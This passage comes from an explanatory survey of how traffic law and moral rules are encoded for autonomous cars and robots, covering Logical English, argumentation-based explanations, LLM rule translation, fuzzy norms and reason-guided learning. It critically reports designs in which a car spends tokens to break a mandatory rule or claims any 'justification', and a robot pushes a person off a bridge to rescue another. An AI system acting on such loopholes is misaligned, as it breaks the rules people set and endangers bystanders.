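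Engineers meet the same problem with safety equipment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three safety valves that each fail with probability 1 in 1,000. If the valves are in the same building, one fire could destroy them all, so the chance that all three fail is higher than 1 in a billion.

The reader also needs to know how close the numbers are to a point where the decision changes. In the burning-room example, the short route beats the long one if the probability that the fire damages the robot is 0.7, but not if it is 0.71. For the car, the decision changes at 0.5. Kolker and colleagues' program accepts verbal estimates, using a scale by the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent on which "chances about even" means 50%, give or take 10 points. Over that range, going straight on causes between 0.8 and 1.2 expected deaths, so the phrase is compatible with either choice.

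Some probabilities come from long experience, such as the failure rate of a component that has been in use for years. Others are experts' estimates for something new, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises treating these estimates as much more in need of updating. Nearly all the numbers in the examples above are invented. A car's estimate of the probability that it will hit A and B would depend on its sensors and a model of its brakes, and the program includes neither.

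Probabilities learned from data still need checking. Van Otterlo's program for an archive decides which researcher may publish a valuable document first, based partly on how often each researcher's work is cited. After training on about ten examples, the program switches its choice from the rarely cited Carol to the often cited Dan, which Van Otterlo thinks makes sense because of Dan's citations. But the learned probability that a researcher has authority is 1.0 for the often cited and 0.99999999 for the rarely cited, even though neither of the rarely cited researchers in the training data made any impact. Choosing Dan therefore scores less than a millionth of a point higher, out of 100, than choosing Carol. Van Otterlo cautions that the numbers are only illustrative because there are so few data. Every rule in the program is readable, but someone who saw only the rules and the final choice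 would think that citations had decided the matter.

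## Traffic rules in controlled English, and who can read them

British drivers have to know the Highway Code, the government's guide to the rules of the road, and an autonomous car on the same roads needs some version of those rules. In *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022) analysed all 307 of the Code's rules by hand and wrote 313 rules in the logic programming language Prolog. Most drivers can't read Prolog, so they couldn't check the result.

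Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, want one text of the traffic rules that both people and cars can use. They write the rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that has fixed sentence patterns and translates automatically into Prolog. So far they have covered only some of the rules on junctions.

### One rule in two languages

Under rule 171, a driver who reaches a junction marked with a stop sign and a solid white line has to stop before crossing that line, and may move off only when the traffic leaves a safe gap. Sartor and Wyner (2025), in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, give this version, with the Prolog that the translator produced:

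| Logical English | Prolog |
|---|---|
| a vehicle must stop behind the line at a junction | `must(A, 'stop behind the line at a junction') :-` |
| if the vehicle is at the junction | `is_at(A, 'the junction'),` |
| and the vehicle sees stop sign | `sees(A, 'stop sign'),` |
| and the vehicle sees solid white line across the road | `sees(A, 'solid white line across the road').` |

In Logical English, "a vehicle" introduces a variable and "the vehicle" refers back to it. Prolog uses the letter A for this. An English reader will assume that "a junction" and "the junction" work the same way, but in the Prolog they are fixed text, so the program cannot distinguish one junction from another. This causes no problems while the car deals with one junction at a time.

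Other gaps are easy to find by comparing the English with the Code. The translated rule doesn't require drivers to wait for a safe gap in the traffic. Under rule 170, a driver should give way to pedestrians crossing, or waiting to cross, a road that the driver is turning into or out of. The Logical English version leaves out the condition that the driver is turning, so it also applies to a car going straight on. A driving instructor could spot both omissions without knowing any programming, which is an advantage over writing the rules in Prolog.

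### A car and an ambulance at a red light

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa run their rules in NetLogo, a simulator in which many vehicles move around a small road network. The simulator handles physical limits, such as the fact that two cars cannot occupy the same space. Each vehicle queries the Prolog program to check whether its intended action is legal.

Two of the rules give permission to enter a junction. One applies to ambulances and the other to any vehicle with a green light, and in both cases the vehicle must not have to give way to another vehicle. Suppose that car 173 and ambulance 253 both face a red light and both drive on:

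| Step | Car 173 | Ambulance 253 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance rule | fails | holds |
| Green-light rule | fails | fails |
| May it enter? | no | yes |
| Monitor's record | possible violation | possible violation |
| Validator's verdict | punishable | mitigated |

The monitor represents a roadside camera. It detects only the colour of the light and whether a vehicle has stopped, so it records both vehicles. The validator, which represents a police officer or judge, then checks whether each vehicle had permission. If it did, the violation is mitigated and carries no penalty.

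The ambulance rule has no emergency condition, so an ambulance returning to the garage may also drive through a red light. Because "does not have to give way" relies on negation as failure, the ambulance will enter the junction if its sensors miss a crossing lorry. A careful reader of the English could notice the missing emergency condition, but the consequence of a missed lorry is harder to notice because the words "it is not the case that" seem to describe the road rather than what the program can derive.

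The monitor's rule has a similar problem. It records a possible violation whenever a vehicle has a red light and has not stopped. Unless the monitor covers only the junction itself, a car still braking for the light would meet both conditions, and the validator would class the violation as punishable because the car has no permission to enter.

### Exceptions and fines

Under these rules, a violation is mitigated only if another rule explicitly permits the action. Sartor and colleagues mention a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency, but nobody can list every such reason in advance. The later framework by Sartor and Wyner therefore adds a condition to rule 171, so that it applies only if there is no exception for the vehicle. Emergency vehicles get an exception. So does any vehicle that meets this condition:

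`if the vehicle has the justification that a justification`

Because of the odd wording, any justification is enough. Sartor and Wyner mean reasons such as taking a patient to hospital, but they also count time constraints as justifications, so the rule as printed gives a car that is running late an exception to the duty to stop. This rule excuses too much, unlike the earlier ones, which excuse too little. A more useful version would list the kinds of justification that count and leave unlisted ones to the validator.

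Their prototype also lets a car break a rule it has no excuse for breaking. Each car has a stock of tokens, and it may break a rule if it has enough of them to pay the penalty. Paying also lowers a number for the car's willingness to take risks:

new willingness = willingness − (penalty ÷ tokens) × willingness

A car that starts with 12 tokens and a willingness of 0.4 ends up with 9 tokens and a willingness of 0.3 after a penalty of 3. The printed program would stop with an error at this step, because the line that looks up the car's willingness is commented out. The program deducts the tokens when it decides that the car can break the rule, before any camera has recorded anything.

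The word "must" in the English version of rule 171 suggests a hard constraint, but the token rule lets the car use tokens to break it. Sartor and Wyner describe a safeguard under which the car obeys a rule if breaking it might cause a collision with someone it can see, but neither the printed token rule nor the exception includes that condition. They present this as a proof of concept, and it would be unfair to judge it as a finished product. Still, someone who approved only the English version would not know that the car could use tokens to break the rule.

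Suppose the rules in the collision example include "a vehicle must not drive on the pavement", with the same exception clause. The car may then steer left at C only if it has a justification. That justification could be that steering left will save A and B, but it could also be just that the car is late, because the clause does not restrict what counts as a justification.

None of this ranks the three options. Someone would have to add a preference, such as "a choice is forbidden if another choice kills fewer people", and the number of deaths for each choice. The program would then forbid going straight on and permit both turns. If the number for going straight on were missing, the program could not derive that another choice kills fewer people, so it would permit going straight on.

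### Why the car hit the tree

People who never read the rules may still want to know why a car acted as it did. *Explaining Non-monotonic Normative Reasoning using Argumentation Theory with Deontic Logic* (Yu and Lu, 2024) describes a system that gives car designers such explanations. The system builds arguments from legal and ethical norms. When the conclusions of two arguments cannot both hold, the argument based on the higher-ranked principle wins.

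In their example, a car carrying a passenger called Roger meets a dog called Pongo in the road. Braking hard would endanger Roger. The car could swerve into a street lamp, which would damage the lamp, or into a tree, which would damage the car but not hurt Roger. The main norms are:

| Norm | Principle behind it |
|---|---|
| Keep Roger safe, so do not brake hard | Citizens' lives have the highest priority |
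| Do not hurt Pongo, so brake hard | An animal's life is worth more than property |
| Do not hurt Pongo and not braking is permitted, so swerve | An animal's life is worth more than property |
| If swerving, hit the tree and spare the lamp | An animal's life is worth more than property |
| If swerving, hit the lamp and spare the car | An animal's life is worth more than property |

The argument against braking defeats the argument for it, because the principle about citizens' lives ranks higher. The car then has to swerve, and it hits the tree because the manufacturer prefers not to damage public property. The system's explanation consists of the norms that led the car to hit the tree, the two principles, and their ranking, so it covers why the car did not brake.

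The explanation omits the manufacturer's preference, which is why the car chose the tree over the lamp. If the norm about the tree were swapped for the one about the lamp, the same list would justify hitting the lamp equally well. Yu and Lu see this as room for the manufacturer's discretion, and the choice between a tree and a lamp matters little. But they also require an explanation to give the reasons for rejecting the alternatives, and this one does not. If the two remaining options were C and D, everybody would want to see the missing preference.

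Their other example has a similar gap. It assumes a future law that gives the only passenger in an autonomous car a driver's responsibilities, so Roger must be sober. The explanation includes the principle that drivers must be able to control the car, which hardly anyone would dispute. It leaves out the principle that an only passenger counts as a driver, because the system reports only the principle behind the last norm in each argument.

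One of the printed axioms also has its implication arrow reversed. If hitting the tree is obligatory and preferred, the axiom makes hitting the lamp obligatory too, while another rule cancels that obligation. Together they produce a contradiction, from which the logic can derive anything. The example about the sober passenger uses the intended direction.

*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) leaves the final decision to the user. Its system puts weights on the facts of a case but not on the ethical principles. It shows the user each way of resolving a conflict and the weight of the objections overridden, so the user can see which part of the dilemma is unresolved. By default, however, this weight is that of the heaviest overridden objection, not the sum of them all. If each death counted as an objection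 of equal weight, the user would see the same weight for killing both A and B as for killing only C.

### Can people check such texts?

Sartor et al. and Yu and Lu both describe their texts as readable or easy to understand, but neither paper tests this on readers. The claim covers two different skills, understanding what a rule requires and foreseeing what the whole set of rules will make the system do in a given situation. The reversed ranks in the aircraft's program caused a reading problem that plain English would probably have prevented. The smart home's designers understood every line but did not foresee its failure to evacuate.

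In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested directly whether people can foresee what a specification allows. They had 62 people, including specialists from formal methods research groups, check specifications in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true over time. Participants first learned the notation and the rules of a capture-the-flag game played on a grid. They then received a starting position and a specification, and had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game for the blue team.

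The researchers expected people to do better if they knew formal methods, had more education, checked simpler specifications, or saw them in a form such as a decision tree instead of a raw formula. On average, participants answered correctly only 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They were better at recognising valid specifications than at rejecting invalid ones. People who knew formal methods tended to be overconfident.

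The tendency to approve is the most worrying result for anyone who relies on a sign-off, because a sign-off is meant to catch bad specifications. The study does not show that people would do as badly with Logical English. Winning a game depends on long sequences of moves, while most road rules concern a single moment, and drivers already know what a red light is for. But Logical English simplifies only the wording of a rule, which is just part of the difficulty.

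Specialists make the same kind of mistake, even when the notation is easy to read. An example by Baldi and colleagues has three arguments, where a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. They remove the first two attacks and conclude that a and b together defeat c, but the only attack left is the one by c on a. The conclusion would be correct if they had removed only the attack on b.

People may find it easier to judge behaviour than rules. *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) describes a study in which people wrote traffic rules for a robot in an industrial building, with areas for storage, loading and parking, and others with heavy pedestrian traffic. Participants first steered the robot around a simulation, then defined the rules they thought appropriate. The system revised these rules using what it learned about the participants'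 preferences. This approach assumes that people can write sensible rules without foreseeing all their effects.

Logical English similarly lets a reader describe a scenario, ask whether a vehicle may enter the junction, and get an answer in English with the steps that led to it. Someone who would never work out that the ambulance rule covers a trip back to the garage could find out this way, but only if they thought to ask. Researchers could fairly easily test whether such queries help by giving drivers faulty junction rules and comparing how many faults they find with and without queries.

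### Language models as translators

Writing hundreds of rules by hand is slow, so researchers have started to use language models for it. In *You Take the High Road, and I’ll Take the Low Road*, Dal Pont, Sartor and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to translate the Highway Code's junction rules into Logical English. The model splits each rule into sentences, picks out the subject, the action, the conditions and words such as "must" or "should", and matches these parts to existing sentence patterns. Its output varied between attempts when it had only general instructions. Adding rule 171 as a worked example made it more consistent.

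A further step finds sentences that match no existing pattern, so that someone can add one. This catches errors of form, but a rule with the wrong meaning could still fit the patterns. Because the output is in English, a person who knows the Highway Code can compare it with the Code.

Kouvaras, Mantenoglou and Artikis (2026), in *LLMs for Executable Multi-Agent System Specification Generation*, use language models to translate prose into a version of the event calculus that can monitor agents as they act. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on seven tasks, including rules for voting, negotiation, argumentation and public transport, with five runs per model and task. The specifications that experts wrote for these tasks had between 9 and 32 rules. For the six tasks with data to run the rules on, Kouvaras et al. compared the results of the generated rules with those of the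 experts' rules, using the f1-score. This score combines the share of a system's answers that are correct with the share of the correct answers it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

On each of the six tasks, at least one model achieved a perfect or nearly perfect score. Claude scored 1 on voting, negotiation, public transport and recognising activities in video, and just under 1 on monitoring ships. GPT-5 scored 1 on argumentation. Newer models may well do better. But no single model was best at everything, and the researchers knew which one to trust only because they could compare the results with the experts' rules, which a user who needs the translator doesn't have.

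The errors they found would be hard for that user to notice:

- In the argumentation task, a concession should take effect if it is not objectionable or if nobody objects. Claude sometimes required both. Logic programs express "or" with two separate rules and "and" with two conditions in one rule, so a reader has to know this convention to see the mistake.
- In the voting task, Gemini left out the rule that clears the votes before a new round. Old votes could then affect later decisions. Every rule it did write could be correct, and a reader would have to notice that one was missing.

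The prose also needs care. Kouvaras and colleagues got the best results by numbering alternative conditions, listing the available actions and telling the model when a term would be defined later. Writing such a description already involves much of the work of formalising the rules.

A prompt can cause a model to leave out part of the law when translating it into logic. *SafeAuto* (2025), a project that combines driving models with traffic rules, uses a prompt that asks for obligations and prohibitions in first-order logic. The prompt lets the model output nothing for a rule that contains only a conditional permission ("may"). Although a permission doesn't require the car to do anything, traffic law often states exceptions as permissions. If one rule prohibits crossing a line and another allows it to pass an obstacle, dropping the permission makes the prohibition absolute, even though the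 remaining rule is translated correctly.

### Norms that hold to a degree

Some words in a rule have no sharp boundary. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, to apply such words. Their example is a care robot that a user asks to open the curtains. If the user is dressed, it opens them. If the user is undressed, it keeps them closed unless the user is "highly distressed". Anyone can read this rule and disagree with it. (An earlier version also made the robot tell the user why the curtains had to stay closed. The new version drops that.)

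What counts as highly distressed is much less readable. The robot takes the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature and works out how well each fits three categories, such as low, medium and high. A table of rules assigns a level of distress to each combination: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. The robot then calculates

D = (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + …) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + …),

where Dᵢ is the level that rule i assigns and wᵢ is how well the user's readings fit that rule. It opens the curtains if D is above 0.6.

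Assadi and Inverardi interpret their example's score of 0.635 as high distress because, they say, the rules for high distress dominate scores above 0.6. Their formula does not support this. If only the medium and high rules apply, they have equal weight at a score of 0.65, so at 0.635 the medium rules still have 55% of the weight. The curtains open once the high rules have just over a third of the weight. That may be the right policy for a distressed person, but Assadi and Inverardi give a different reason for the threshold.

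The size of the table is also unclear. Four readings with three categories each give 81 combinations, and the printed procedure goes through these 81. The paper gives a maximum of 243 rules, which also counts the three possible conclusions. A table with all 243 would assign all three distress levels, low, medium and high, to every combination. The score would then be 0.5 for everyone, and the robot would never open the curtains for an undressed user.

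Even the word "dressed" depends on hidden arithmetic. The user gives each type of clothing a value, and the robot adds the values and compares the total with a threshold, such as 0.8. To avoid counting a second pair of socks, the procedure printed in the paper skips any value it has already added. If the user rates both tops and trousers at 0.4, a person wearing both therefore scores 0.4 and counts as undressed. The paper's formula adds the two types separately and reaches 0.8, so the same person counts as dressed.

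A nurse could approve the curtain rule but would need a different kind of evidence to approve the numbers. The most useful evidence would probably be a set of sample patients with the robot's decision for each.

### Reasons that govern a learning agent

The thesis *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* keeps the moral rules explicit while the agent learns how to act on them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. The thesis adds a separate module of reasons, each linking a fact to an obligation. The module also contains priorities for when obligations conflict.

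The test case is a robot that delivers a package across a narrow bridge. The robot has an obligation to rescue anyone in the water and not to push anyone off the bridge. It learns these rules from a moral judge, who could be a group of people with a stake in the system. If the robot ignores a drowning person, the judge tells it that having someone in the water was a reason to rescue them, and the robot adds the rule. The judge can teach it priorities in the same way.

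A person can therefore read which reasons the robot recognises and how it ranks them, but not how it carries out a rescue, because that skill is in a trained neural network. The thesis suggests enforcing the ban on pushing people with shielding, which blocks actions that would break a constraint. In early experiments with a simulated judge and simulated bridges, the robot learned the reasons and acted on them.

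The priorities are short enough for anyone to read, but their consequences can be surprising. If rescuing people ranks above not pushing them, the robot may push one person off the bridge to reach another who is drowning. The thesis describes this as arguably justifiable. Many people who agree that rescuing someone from drowning is more important than keeping clear of pedestrians would be appalled to see it, much as they object to Ian shoving the man off the footbridge.

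The reasons in this example also don't include numbers. "Someone is in the water" is true whether there is one person in the water or five. Suppose a car with this design learned from the collision example using the facts "someone is ahead", "someone is on the pavement" and "someone is in the car". A judge who saw it kill A and B might teach it that the duty not to hit people ahead outranks the duty not to hit people on the pavement. The car would then steer left and kill C, which is one of the two answers that minimise deaths. It would still steer left if there were one person ahead and five on the pavement.
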